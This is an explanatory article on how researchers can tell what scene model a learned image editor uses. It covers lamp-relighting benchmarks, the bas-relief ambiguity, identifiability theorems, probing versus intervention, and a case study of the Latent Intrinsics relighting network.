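# How to find out what model of a scene a learned image editor uses

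## What an image editor has to infer, and what it means to say it has a model of the scene

A learned image editor is a neural-network system that takes an image, together with an instruction, a mask or a reference image, and returns a changed image. Such editors have become everyday tools, and people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's software alone, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Image editors relight rooms, remove objects and add reflections. The results often look right, although nobody gave the network a 3D model of the room or equations for how surfaces reflect light.

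To look right, an edited image has to agree with facts that the original does not show directly, such as where the light is or where a new shadow would fall. Working out these facts from an image is called physical inference. Researchers want to know how much physical inference an editor does, how its network represents the results, and whether the edited image depends on them.

### One edit: switching on a lamp

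*Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) tests how well image editors can switch a light on or off in a photograph. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, with the two in each pair identical except that a bulb on a stand was on in one and off in the other. They gave six leading editors one photograph from each pair, asked them to switch the bulb on or off, and compared each result with the other photograph in the pair, pixel by pixel.

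Because light is additive, the light in the "on" photograph is the light that was already there plus the lamp's contribution. The editor has to supply only that contribution, which depends on nearly everything in the room.

The lamp's position matters, in depth as well as across the picture. *LightLab* (Magar, Hertz and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor trained specifically to control lamps. In one of its failures, switching off a street lamp close to the camera also removed the red light on a pagoda in the distance. Surface orientation matters too, because a wall that faces the bulb brightens more than one the light only grazes. So do materials. Plaster scatters light evenly, polished metal returns a highlight, and a mirror that showed a dark lamp must now show a lit one.

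The editor also has to infer which objects stand between the lamp and a surface, because these occluders cast new shadows. In one scene that Küchler and colleagues photographed, a dove was flying through the room, and Google's Nano Banana 2 added the dove's shadow to the wall. Finally, the editor has to preserve the existing light, including shadows that come from a window or a ceiling lamp. When the open-source Qwen-Image-Edit switched the bulb off, it also changed a highlight on the wall and the shadows of some chairs, none of which the bulb had caused. Every editor shown failed on a glass cabinet full of glasses, where light bounces several times before it reaches the camera.

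Many cameras lower the exposure when a lamp comes on, so the rest of the room can darken even in an accurate photograph. Küchler and colleagues therefore allowed any lamp brightness and colour, and any exposure and white balance, and scored only the pattern of the change. The best editors came close to the real photographs by this measure, but all six made larger errors where little of the lamp's light reached.

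### The image-formation equation and intrinsic images

The simplest account of how a scene becomes an image takes two lines:

pixel value = albedo × shading

shading = light intensity × cos θ

Albedo is the fraction of light that a surface reflects, however it is lit. The angle θ lies between the surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface) and the direction to the light. When light arrives head-on, cos θ is 1. At 60 degrees the same beam spreads over twice the area, so each point receives half as much light. At 90 degrees the light runs parallel to the surface, which receives none. *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images* (Barrow and Tenenbaum, 1978) gives the equation as L = I × R × cos i, for an ideally matte surface under a single point light source.

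For the lamp, distance and obstruction come in as well:

added pixel value = albedo × V × (P / d²) × cos θ

P is the lamp's intensity at one metre and d is the distance in metres. V is 1 where the lamp has a clear line to the surface and 0 where something blocks it. If P is 1, a patch of albedo 0.5 that lies one metre away and tilts 60 degrees from the light gains 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. A patch of the same material two metres away, facing the lamp, gains 0.5 × ¼ × 1 = 0.125. If a chair blocks the light, V is 0 and the patch gains nothing. Each factor is a fact about the room, but the photograph doesn't record them separately. A pixel holds only a product, so grey paint in strong light and white paint in weak light can produce the same pixel value.

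The equation has limits that matter for judging editors. It describes light, but an image file stores numbers that the camera has adjusted for display, so researchers have to undo that adjustment before applying the equation. It also covers only matte surfaces and direct light, so a network that followed the two lines exactly would still get the mirror and the glass cabinet wrong. As Barrow and Tenenbaum note, how other surfaces reflect light depends on the directions from which it arrives and leaves.

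Barrow and Tenenbaum proposed that an early stage of vision, in animals or machines, should turn a picture into a set of maps, which they named intrinsic images. Each map is aligned with the picture and records one property of the surface visible at each point. Part of their argument was that people see a black sheet of paper as black and a white sheet as white, even when the black sheet is in sunlight and reflects more light than the white sheet in shadow.

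The intrinsic images that matter most for editing are depth (the distance from the camera), surface normals, albedo and shading. Depth and normals overlap, because the change in depth from one pixel to the next largely determines the normals. The 1978 paper has a map of incoming light where later work usually has shading. As a check, *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem, 2023) multiplies the albedo map by the shading map, which should give back the image.

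### Explicit and implicit scene models

One way to switch on the lamp is to estimate all these quantities and then compute the new picture from them. *LuxRemix* (2026) describes the first step, inverse rendering, as recovering geometry, materials and lighting from images. A renderer, a program that computes an image from such a description, does the second. In *Thinking in Blender* (2026), the description is a file for the 3D graphics program Blender. Because the file stores geometry, materials and lights separately, a user can add or remove a light and render the room again without changing anything else. Geometry, materials and lights stored this way make up an explicit scene model, and anyone can open the file and measure how far the lamp is from the wall.

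A single photograph does not determine a 3D scene, and Magar and colleagues remark that attempts to recover one often give unappealing pictures. *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) adds that errors in the scene estimates are hard to control, and that a system relying on them can show only the effects its designers chose to represent.

A learned editor has no scene file. Training adjusts the network until its edited images match examples, and no part of the network is designed to store a lamp's position. Its internal activity may still contain information about geometry, materials or light. Such information would be an implicit scene model, which can't be read directly the way a scene file can.

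Many systems fall between the two. *PIXLRelight* (2026) estimates a mesh and materials from a photograph and lets the user place lights in Blender. A network then produces the relit image from the original photograph and the intrinsic images that Blender computed, but not from Blender's finished picture. LightLab uses less explicit geometry, receiving only an estimated depth map along with the photograph. The map seems to have made little difference. For switching lamps fully on or off, LightLab scored 23.2 decibels both with and without it on a standard measure of pixel agreement. The network may get enough geometry from the photograph alone, or the measure may be too coarse to show a difference, since Magar and colleagues themselves suspect that whole-image scores hide small shadows and reflections.

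Some recent products also do more than map one image to another. Mint's *Meta's latest AI model can generate images, websites and even QR codes* reports that Meta's Muse Image calls search and coding tools and revises its own drafts. OpenAI's Images 2.6 lets developers set how much the model plans a scene before generating it. A system that writes code could in principle build an explicit scene model, and a study of the image network alone would miss that scene model.

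### How the networks produce an image

Each layer of a neural network uses learned weights to combine the numbers that the previous layer produced. The weights stay the same from one image to the next. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are called its activations. A transformer, a common design for recent image generators, receives the image as a grid of patches with a list of numbers for each, and every layer updates each list using the others. Information about a lamp in one corner can therefore reach the patch of floor where a shadow belongs.

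A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns through a contest. A generator makes images, a second network tries to tell them from real photographs, and training improves both. The generator starts from a latent code, a list of numbers that determines most of what the picture will show. Bhattad and colleagues summarise StyleGAN, a widely studied GAN, in two equations:

w = f(z)

image = g(w, n)

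The network f turns a random code z into a second code w, and the network g turns w into a picture, with noise n adding small variations. Adding an offset to w changes the picture, and some offsets relight it. This makes GANs convenient to study, but they are awkward for editing real photographs. Editing a photograph requires first finding a code that reproduces it, and known offsets worked unreliably on the codes found by the methods available in 2023.

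Most current work on editing concerns diffusion models, which use a network trained to remove random noise added to images. To make a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of a series of denoising steps. At every step, the network's output implies a guess of the finished image, called the clean estimate, which is vague at first and becomes sharper. LightLab takes 15 steps, which last about five seconds in total.

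Many diffusion models, including LightLab, denoise a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the image into a much smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that turns such a grid back into an image. For an edit, LightLab encodes the original photograph and gives it to the network alongside the noise at every step. The network produces new activations at each step, so a researcher who looks for depth or lighting in them has to choose a step as well as a layer.

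### Three claims about a scene model

The statement that an editor has a model of the scene can mean three things, which need different evidence.

The behavioural claim is that the outputs are what they would be if the system had a scene model. For example, if the lamp in the original photograph is moved, the shadows in the edited one move as geometry requires. Testing this claim requires only inputs and outputs, as in the lamp benchmark. However, correct outputs do not show how the system produces them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. Its predictions are perfect, but it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

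The readability claim is that information about the scene can be read from the activations. Li and colleagues offer a definition that fits the lamp well. Let W be the room and α the camera, so that α(W) is the photograph. Cut the network at some layer, and call the part before the cut f₁ and the part after it f₂. The activations at the cut contain a model of the room if there is a simple function g for which

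g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W)

where φ(W) is a property of the room, such as the depth at each point. In practice g is an activation probe, a small model trained to predict the property from the activations. It has to be simple, often linear, because a powerful g could do the inference itself and the result would then reveal little about the network.

Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can read the property directly from the network's input or from its output. The input condition matters for LightLab, which receives a depth map, so finding depth in its activations would not be evidence that it had inferred depth. The output condition excludes a network trained to draw depth maps, since it would almost certainly have to represent depth somewhere.

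The use claim is that the system uses this information to make the output. It does not follow from readability. The scene information might sit in one part of the activations while the later layers draw only on another part. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same separation for brains and machines alike: an internal state can carry relevant information in an easily decoded form and still have no effect on behaviour. In the notation of Li and colleagues, with z for the activations at the cut, use means that

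h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

where h measures some aspect of the output, such as the place where a shadow falls, and φ₂ predicts that aspect from the scene information alone. The natural test is an intervention, which changes the activations while the network runs to see whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews, in which one neuron followed the reviewer's mood. When researchers fixed that neuron at zero the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one it wrote positive text. The equivalent for the lamp would be to shift the encoded lamp to the left and watch whether the shadows swing to the right.

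Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires that activations that represent a property be able to misrepresent it. This makes an editor's mistakes informative. Suppose an activation probe indicates that the network represents a vase as closer to the wall than it is. If the vase's new shadow is wrong in exactly the way that this error predicts, that is evidence that the network uses the representation to draw the shadow. A correct shadow could not give this kind of evidence.

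All three claims can be true to varying degrees. The equations hold only approximately in real networks, and Li and colleagues point out that a network may combine a partial model with rules of thumb, or have a model that works only for some inputs. For example, an editor could have a usable model of living rooms but no model of a street with a pagoda at the far end.

The claims also require different levels of access to test. Testing the behavioural claim requires only the editor's outputs. Testing readability requires the activations, which in practice means having the network's weights or the developer's help. Testing use directly requires changing the activations mid-run. Of the six editors in the lamp test, four are commercial products and two, Qwen-Image-Edit and Flux 2 Dev, are open. Google's Nano Banana Pro, which came closest to the real photographs, is commercial, so outsiders can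 test only the behavioural claim on it.

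## Why a correct image does not reveal the model behind it

An edited image can match a real photograph exactly without revealing what model of the scene the editor used. A pixel value of 0.4, for example, could be albedo 0.8 times shading 0.5 or albedo 0.5 times shading 0.8, and a single photograph allows this split to vary independently at each pixel. At the extreme, the photograph could show a flat matte print of the room under even light, with all the variation in the albedo.

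More photographs from the same position, under different lights, narrow the options. If the pixel falls from 0.4 to 0.2, its shading must have halved, because its albedo has not changed. The same surface normals must also account for the shading in every photograph. Recovering shape and albedo in this way is called photometric stereo. Three photographs are enough if the directions and strengths of the lights are known, as Brahimi, Quéau and colleagues (2019) recount in *On the well-posedness of uncalibrated photometric stereo under general lighting*. If the lights are unknown, an ambiguity remains that more photographs of the same kind cannot remove.

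### The bas-relief ambiguity

A bas-relief is a sculpture carved in shallow depth that looks fully rounded from the front. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, proved that the effect is much more general than sculpture. Let f(x, y) be the height of a surface towards the camera at image position (x, y), and replace it with

f′(x, y) = λf(x, y) + μx + νy, where λ > 0

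The number λ flattens or stretches the relief, while μ and ν tilt the whole surface. If the albedo and the lights change to match, every image of the new surface is identical to an image of the old one, including the shadows. The proof assumes a matte surface, distant lights and parallel lines of sight. Parallel lines of sight are a good approximation for a small object seen from far away. The proof also leaves out light that bounces from one part of the surface to another.

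The reason is a cancellation between two matrices. At each point, let b be the albedo times the unit normal, and let ℓ be a vector that points towards the light and whose length is the light's intensity. Wherever the light reaches, the pixel value is b · ℓ, which is the albedo × intensity × cos θ of the image-formation equation. For the new surface,

b′ = Gb and ℓ′ = G⁻ᵀℓ

where G⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of G, and

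```
    | λ   0   −μ |
G = | 0   λ   −ν |
    | 0   0    1 |
```

The normal of the old surface points along (−∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y, 1). Multiplying this by G gives (−λ∂f/∂x − μ, −λ∂f/∂y − ν, 1), which is the direction of the normal of f′. The pixel value stays the same:

b′ · ℓ′ = bᵀGᵀG⁻ᵀℓ = bᵀℓ = b · ℓ

Suppose a point has albedo 0.5 and unit normal (0.6, 0, 0.8), and is lit head-on by a light of intensity 1. Halving the relief without tilting it means setting λ = 0.5 and μ = ν = 0. G then halves the first two components of b, and G⁻ᵀ doubles the first two components of ℓ.

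| | Original surface | Half the relief |
|---|---|---|
| b | (0.3, 0, 0.4) | (0.15, 0, 0.4) |
| Albedo (length of b) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Angle between normal and camera direction | 37° | 21° |
| ℓ | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (1.2, 0, 0.8) |
| Light intensity (length of ℓ) | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Angle between light and camera direction | 37° | 56° |
| Pixel value b · ℓ | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 |

A flatter, slightly darker surface under a stronger light from further to the side gives the same pixel value. The same new light also reproduces the pixel values at every other point on the surface.

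The shadows match too. Under the original light, a ridge that rises 4 cm from a flat background casts a shadow reaching 4 × 0.6/0.8 = 3 cm to the side. The flattened ridge rises only 2 cm, but its light comes in at a lower angle, so its shadow also reaches 2 × 1.2/0.8 = 3 cm.

Any invertible matrix cancels in the pixel equation, but most would turn the normals into a set that no continuous surface could have. On a real surface, going right and then up must lead to the same height as going up and then right. Belhumeur and colleagues showed that only matrices of the form G preserve this property in general, apart from an overall exchange of brighter lights for darker albedo.

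Even without the matching change in albedo, the difference is hard to see. When Belhumeur and colleagues rendered a human head with λ between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the albedo unchanged, the front views gave few clues to the true shape, though flattening by a factor of ten could show in the shading. People seem to have the same difficulty with real objects. In an experiment that Belhumeur and colleagues cite, subjects judged the surface orientation of photographed sculptures at about 300 points. Their answers fitted together into a surface of roughly the right shape, but they consistently misjudged its relief and slant.

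The ambiguity holds only if the whole scene undergoes the same transformation. Leonardo da Vinci complained that shadows in low relief look foreshortened. For a single figure, moving the light can correct this. But in a relief with many figures, the sculptor flattens each one separately, and the shadows one figure casts on another come out wrong. An editor that flattened each piece of furniture by a different amount would also get the shadows cast from one piece onto another wrong.

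### What real photographs add

Real photographs break every assumption of the proof, and most of these departures give away more about the scene.

Perspective is the most general way to narrow down the shape. Lines of sight fan out from a real camera, so a point that moves in depth along its line of sight also moves sideways, and the transformed normals no longer fit together into a surface. Papadhimitri and Favaro (2013) proved in *A New Perspective on Uncalibrated Photometric Stereo* that the shape has a unique solution under perspective. Their result still needs several photographs and a matte surface, and the perspective may be too slight to measure for a small object far from the camera. Soft light also helps. Brahimi and colleagues studied an approximation that captures about 87% of general lighting. Even with parallel lines of sight, it leaves only the choice between a shape and its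 inside-out version.

Glossy surfaces show highlights where the normal lies halfway between the directions to the light and the camera. In the worked example, the original surface tilts by 18 degrees there. Flattening reduces that tilt to 9 degrees, but the new light would put the highlight where the flattened surface tilts by 28 degrees, which is in a different part of the image. Drbohlav and Chantler proved in *Can Two Specular Pixels Calibrate Photometric Stereo?* that highlights in two photographs, taken under two different lights, resolve the ambiguity except in special arrangements of the lights.

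Light that bounces between surfaces also carries information about their shape, because its strength depends on the distances between them, which flattening changes. Chandraker, Kahl and Kriegman showed in *Reflections on the Generalized Bas-Relief Ambiguity* that this light determines the shape of a general surface with hollows, but not of one with the same cross-section along its whole length, such as a long straight groove. They also expect difficulty with surfaces whose cross-section is nearly constant, because the estimates are sensitive to noise.

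These proofs concern several photographs, but an editor usually receives only one. It has to supply the missing information from what it learned in training about typical scenes. Such knowledge can be very effective. Belhumeur and colleagues proved that if the albedo is known, or if all the lights are equally strong, λ can only be 1 or −1, and cast shadows can then show which. Knowing the usual shape of a face or a chair works too. But such knowledge comes from other photographs. By the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, computation on a photograph cannot add information about the scene that the photograph lacks. For an unfamiliar object, or a relief carved to look like a familiar one, the editor may infer the wrong shape and still produce a convincing picture.

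### What a network can learn from images alone

A similar problem arises in training networks. Suppose a few hidden factors, such as the brightness of a lamp and the albedo of a wall, determine each image. A network trained on many such images may not learn a disentangled representation, meaning one that represents each factor separately.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone cannot guarantee that a model separates the factors behind them. If there are at least two factors, and they are statistically independent and have a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one, but the new factors have exactly the same joint distribution as the old.

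The proof rescales each factor so that it follows a standard bell curve and then rotates the result. For brightness B and albedo A, after rescaling, one such rotation is

u = (B + A)/√2 and v = (B − A)/√2

Independent bell-curve variables stay independent under rotation, so u and v have the same distribution as B and A. A program that draws pictures from B and A can therefore be rewritten to start from u and v and compute B = (u + v)/√2 and A = (u − v)/√2 first. The two programs produce the same images equally often, so the images alone give a learning method no basis for choosing B and A over u and v, even with unlimited data.

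The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data. A learning method may still have a built-in preference for solutions that match the structure of real scenes. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), some models may naturally converge on the true factors. It is also doubtful that the factors are independent in photographs, since strong sunlight and green leaves, for example, tend to occur together. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one.

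Their experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice. They trained more than 12,000 small networks with six methods on seven sets of simple images, and scored how well each network separated the factors. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used in training. So networks with the same design, data and training objective differed a lot in how they arranged the same information. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the high-scoring networks without labels for the true factors.

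For image editors, this mainly casts doubt on the claim that one particular unit or direction in the activations is *the* albedo. It casts less doubt on the claim that albedo can be read from the activations. A linear activation probe could recover A from u and v, because A is a weighted sum of the two. However, a researcher has to train that probe on known albedos, which supplies the supervision that the theorem shows is missing from the images.

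### Why pairs of photographs help

Two photographs of one room under different lights carry extra information, because whatever differs between them must be due to the light. The network described in *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* learned from pairs of this kind. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what such training can guarantee. Write the two images as

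x = F(c, s) and x̃ = F(c, s̃)

where c is the content, which both images share, and s is the style, which may change. Here the content is the room and the style is the lighting. The theorems need three main conditions:

- F is smooth and invertible, so that an image determines both the room and the lighting.
- The probability density of rooms and lightings is smooth and positive almost everywhere. Room and lighting may depend on each other.
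- Every aspect of the lighting has some chance of changing between the two images and, when it does, can move to any nearby value.

In the version closest to common practice, a network g turns each image into a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is the number of content variables. Training minimises

average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term penalises any difference between the codes for the two images. If the code depended on the lighting at all, some change of lighting would alter it and raise this term. The second term, H, is the entropy, which rewards codes that spread out over the available range. Without it, the network could give every image the same code. At the minimum,

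g(x) = r(c)

for some invertible function r. The code then contains all the information about the room and none beyond it.

The theorem guarantees that the code matches the content only up to an unknown function r. If the content were a single depth d, the code could be a rescaled log d, 1/d or d³. If the content included a depth d and an albedo a, the code could hold rescaled versions of d + a and d − a. Training on pairs can separate the room from the lighting, but the theorem does not guarantee that geometry and albedo are separated within the room.

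Which properties the learned code captures depends on what varies between the paired images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on rendered objects under a spotlight, scoring how well the code predicted each property from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). When only colours changed between the paired images, the spotlight's position scored 0.91, because it had stayed the same and so counted as content. When positions changed as well, it scored 0.07. Similarly, an editor trained on pairs in which the lamp changes colour but never moves could treat the lamp's position as part of the room. The guarantee was also imperfect in practice, since the object's rotation stayed fixed in the colours-only test too but scored only 0.30.

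The code can contain information about light even if the separation succeeded, because style that depends on content can be partly predicted from that content. In a numerical test with this dependence, the code predicted content almost perfectly (0.99) but also predicted style (0.80). Similarly, a code for a beach would contain some information about the sun.

All three conditions are hard to meet with real photographs. The first fails whenever two different rooms can produce the same image, as in the bas-relief ambiguity or when something is hidden behind a sofa. Perspective, gloss and bounced light help here too, because they narrow down which scenes could have produced the image. The density condition assumes continuous variables, whereas a chair is either in the room or not. The third condition is hard to meet with a few fixed lamps, because switching between them does not produce every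 nearby lighting. If someone moves a cup between the two photographs, the content itself has changed. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, a perfectly minimised objective and the right number n. A general-purpose editor trained to follow written instructions may not have been trained with this objective.

When these conditions fail, a positive theorem guarantees nothing, though the network may still learn a good code. The bas-relief theorem is a negative result, so breaking its assumptions can make the shape recoverable.

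### Equal outputs, different activations

Even a perfect record of an editor's outputs leaves its internal coding open. Split the network into f₁ and f₂ at some layer, as before, take any invertible function r, and define a second editor by

f₁′ = r ∘ f₁ and f₂′ = f₂ ∘ r⁻¹

The second editor recodes the activations and then undoes the recoding, so the two editors return the same picture for every input, and no test of their outputs could tell them apart. The recoding and its inverse cancel inside the network, just as G and G⁻ᵀ cancel. Whether ordinary training would ever produce both editors is an empirical question.

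Tests of the two editors' activations might give different results. If r is linear and a linear probe works on the first editor, another linear probe will work equally well on the second. If r is strongly nonlinear, linear probes can succeed on one editor and fail on the other, even though both contain the same information. A failed activation probe is therefore weak evidence that an editor lacks a scene model.

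A successful probe can also mislead. Suppose one editor encodes an object's true relief f and the light ℓ, while another encodes ½f and the matching light ℓ′. Both could relight a distant matte object identically. A linear activation probe trained on true depths would produce the same depth map for both, because the probe trained on the second editor would double its values. The map would show that the activations determine the depth, but not which relief the editor encodes, and that question may have no unique answer.

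Questions about how the editor uses the encoded geometry are better defined. If a researcher changes the activations so that an encoded ridge becomes twice as high, its shadow should become twice as long under the same encoded light, whatever units the network uses. Some edits would also distinguish an editor that uses the true relief from one that uses half of it. The second editor would draw the object too flat from the side, and would misplace the highlights if asked to make it glossy.

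## A relighting network built without any physical model

The network described in *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* takes a photograph of a scene and a reference photograph, usually of a different scene, and returns the first scene lit like the second. It is a good controlled case because its designers know what went into it. They gave it no depth maps, normals, albedos or lighting measurements, and no equation for how surfaces reflect light. Any information it has about surfaces must therefore come from the training photographs or from the design of the network and its training.

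### The training photographs

The photographs come from the Multi-Illumination dataset, which Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild*. They mounted a motorized flash beside a camera and photographed each scene 25 times, once for each of a fixed set of flash directions relative to the camera. For 18 of these directions, the flash lights the scene only by bouncing off a wall or the ceiling. For the other seven, the beam falls directly on at least part of the view. They turned off the room lights and shut the blinds, which kept other light below 1% of the flash. The relighting network's designers used 1,015 indoor scenes, or 25,375 photographs, and trained it on 985 of the scenes.

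Because the flash directions are the same in every room, a network can do much of the task by learning how a flash to the upper left changes a picture, without placing a light in a 3D scene. Every photograph also shows a chrome ball and a grey ball at its bottom edge, which serve as light probes. When Murmann and colleagues trained their own networks, they covered both balls with black squares so that the networks could not infer the lighting from them. The relighting study left the balls visible, so its network may have relied partly on them. It would not have needed to, because the rest of the scene also holds a fair amount of information about the light. With the balls covered, one of Murmann and colleagues' networks estimated the direction of the main light with an average error of 26.6 degrees.

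### Scene features and a light vector

The relighting network is an autoencoder, with an encoder E and a decoder D. Let I₁ and I₂ be photographs of the same room under two different lights. The encoder turns each into two codes:

E(I₁) = (S₁, L₁) and E(I₂) = (S₂, L₂)

S stands for the scene features, which are grids of numbers at five resolutions, from 128 × 128 positions down to 8 × 8. L is the light vector, which has only 16 numbers. The encoder computes L by averaging over all positions, so none of its entries correspond to particular places in the picture.

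The two codes differ enormously in size. By the published dimensions, a photograph of 256 × 256 pixels yields about 1.8 million scene-feature numbers, nine times as many as the photograph itself contains. The scene features could easily hold the whole photograph, lighting included, and only the training objective discourages this. The objective is

relighting error + 0.1 × scene mismatch + 0.0001 × light-spread term

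The decoder combines the scene features of one photograph with the light vector of the other, and the result, D(S₁, L₂), should look like I₂. The relighting error measures how the two images differ in pixel values, local structure and edges. It also includes a plain reconstruction, in which D(S₂, L₂) should reproduce I₂.

The scene mismatch is the distance between S₁ and S₂, which show the same room and so should be equal. As in the objective of von Kügelgen and colleagues, whose guarantee does not cover a dataset with 25 fixed lights, a small further term keeps the features spread out. It uses a quantity called the coding rate,

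R(S) = log det(I + (d / nλ²) SᵀS)

where n is the number of positions, d is the number of features at each, I is here the identity matrix and λ is a constant. R is large when the feature vectors point in many directions and small when they are nearly parallel. Training pushes R towards the value it would have for random directions. The light-spread term does the same for the light vectors.

### The bottleneck

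During training, the light vector comes from I₂, the same photograph that the decoder has to produce. The network could most easily reach a low error by packing a description of I₂ into the light vector and ignoring S₁. But in use, the reference photograph shows a different room, and parts of that room would then appear in the result.

The designers' defence is a restriction on how the light vector enters the decoder:

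F′ = F × (1 + α tanh(MLP(L)))

F is a grid of decoder activations, with many channels at each position. The MLP, a small neural network, turns the 16 light numbers into one number per channel, and tanh squeezes each of these to between −1 and 1. With α = 0.005, the light vector can multiply a channel only by a factor between 0.995 and 1.005. The factor is the same at every position, so the light vector cannot draw an object, such as a chair, in one corner of the image.

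Later layers can amplify these tiny changes. Suppose two channels both hold 1 at some position, and a later layer computes 100 times their difference. If the light vector sets the factors to 1.005 and 0.995, the result is 1. If it swaps them, the result is −1. At a position where both channels hold 0, the result is 0 either way. So the light vector can reverse the lighting of a surface, but the scene features determine where in the picture this happens.

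The same example shows that a network could get around the restriction. In exact arithmetic, a narrow range of numbers can carry as much information as a wide one, and a network could in principle learn to amplify a hidden picture too. A small α makes this harder to learn, but experiments are needed to find out whether it makes it hard enough.

### How well the network relights

The designers tested the network on photographs of scenes it had not seen, relighting each using 12 random references from other scenes. They compared each result with the real photograph under the intended light. The table gives the root-mean-square error, with pixel values from −1 to 1. The colour correction rescales red, green and blue by one factor each, which removes overall colour shifts and leaves errors in the pattern of light. SA-AE is an earlier relighting network, and its light labels identify which of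 the 25 lights was used.

| System | Raw error | Error after colour correction |
|---|---|---|
| Input photograph, unchanged | 0.384 | 0.312 |
| SA-AE, trained with light labels | 0.288 | 0.232 |
| SA-AE, trained without them | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| Latent Intrinsics | 0.297 | 0.222 |
| Latent Intrinsics, no limit on the scaling | 0.471 | 0.352 |

Without the limit, the network did worse than a program that returns the photograph untouched. The exact value of α mattered much less, and values from 0.0005 to 0.01 all gave raw errors between 0.297 and 0.314. SA-AE also compresses the lighting into a short code, but it has no such limit on scaling. When the designers trained it without labels, parts of the reference scene showed up in its pictures. A short code alone does not seem to be enough to keep the reference scene out, although the two networks differ in other ways.

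The network cut the corrected error by 29% compared with leaving the photograph unchanged, a modest gain. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable. Light from the flash bounces off walls whose colour and distance vary between rooms, so even with the same flash direction, a reference photograph never shows exactly the same light as the correct output.

### The picture with the light vector switched off

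If α is set to 0 after training, F′ equals F and the light vector has no effect. The decoder still produces a picture, in which strong light and dark shadows are largely gone but surface colours remain. The designers treat this picture as an albedo map and conclude that the model "knows" albedo, although it was trained without any albedo maps.

They scored the maps against human judgements of lightness. For pairs of points in photographs, people had judged which surface was lighter, or that neither was. In a map, one point counts as lighter if its value is larger by more than a threshold, such as 10%. The score is the percentage of pairs on which the map differs from the human judgement, with more weight on the pairs that people were sure about.

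The raw maps disagreed with human judgements on 29.0% of pairs. Choosing the best threshold using human judgements of other photographs reduced this to 19.1%, and also flattening the maps to remove small variations in colour reduced it to 15.8%. Intrinsic Diffusion, a system trained on computer graphics with known albedos, scored 22.6% without these steps and 17.1% with both. The ranking of the two systems therefore depends on the post-processing, and choosing the threshold adds a little of the supervision that the network was meant to do without. The network's best scores came from a version trained with α = 0.01. The version that relit photographs most accurately scored 31.8%, 19.5% and 16.0%.

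The designers distrust the measure, which seems to favour odd colours and maps with only a few distinct levels. Foggin and Smith (2026), in *CROCODILIGHT*, report that adding 0.5 to every pixel value in the albedo maps of another system, Ordinal Shading, reduced its disagreement from 24.9% to 15.3%. The addition only shrinks the ratios between pixel values and adds no information about surfaces. For example, a value of 0.25 next to 0.20 (25% lighter) becomes 0.75 next to 0.70 (7% lighter) and counts as equal.

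Even a perfect score would leave open what the network represents. Averaging the 25 photographs of a room gives

average photograph = albedo × average shading

for matte surfaces. The flash directions cover the upper hemisphere evenly, so the average shading should be fairly uniform and the average photograph should look much like an albedo map, apart from darker corners and undersides. Training spreads the light vectors out, and removing their influence may leave the decoder with something close to typical light. In that case the network would have learned how the room looks in soft light, without separating albedo from shading. Comparing the maps with real averages of the 25 photographs, especially under tables and in corners, would help to decide between the two explanations.

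The maps also hardly change when the lighting of the input changes, whereas those of Intrinsic Diffusion shift in colour. But the scene-mismatch term rewards this stability, and a picture of the room in soft light would be just as stable.

The result also doesn't establish readability as Li and colleagues define it, because the decoder that draws the map is a large nonlinear network, not a simple activation probe. Setting α to 0, however, intervenes on the light vector. Lighting disappears from the picture and the objects stay, so the network uses that vector to light the scene.

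### What the designers built in and what emerged

The designers imposed the separation of scene from light by choosing training pairs that differ only in lighting, penalising scene features that change with the light, and limiting the light code to 16 numbers with a narrow path into the decoder. Finding that the scene features and the light code hold different information therefore mostly confirms that the training worked. The designers did not specify what the scene features should contain or how the decoder should turn a change in the 16 numbers into new shading and highlights, so the network learned both in training.

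Cast shadows could reveal whether the scene features contain geometry. The light vector multiplies each channel by the same factor everywhere, so the scene features must determine where a new shadow falls. If the network drew new shadows accurately in unfamiliar rooms, that would be good evidence that the features contain the shapes and positions of objects. In *Latent Intrinsics Meets Diffusion Models for Indoor Scene Relighting*, Xing, Groh and colleagues (2024) compared the network with a successor they had built, using the same test images, and found that the older network failed to produce accurate cast shadows and highlights and struggled to remove existing shadows. They judged this by eye from a few examples and were promoting a rival system, but the original study didn't measure shadows. The older network's designers only speculate that its features contain depth.

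The chrome ball is a finer test of reflections. In the relit pictures, the reflections in the ball change with the light, while the reflected room keeps its layout. This is hard because the ball is small and contributes little to the training error. However, the same kind of ball sits at the bottom of every photograph, and every scene uses the same set of flash directions. The network could therefore have learned where the highlight belongs on that ball without learning how curved mirrors work in general.

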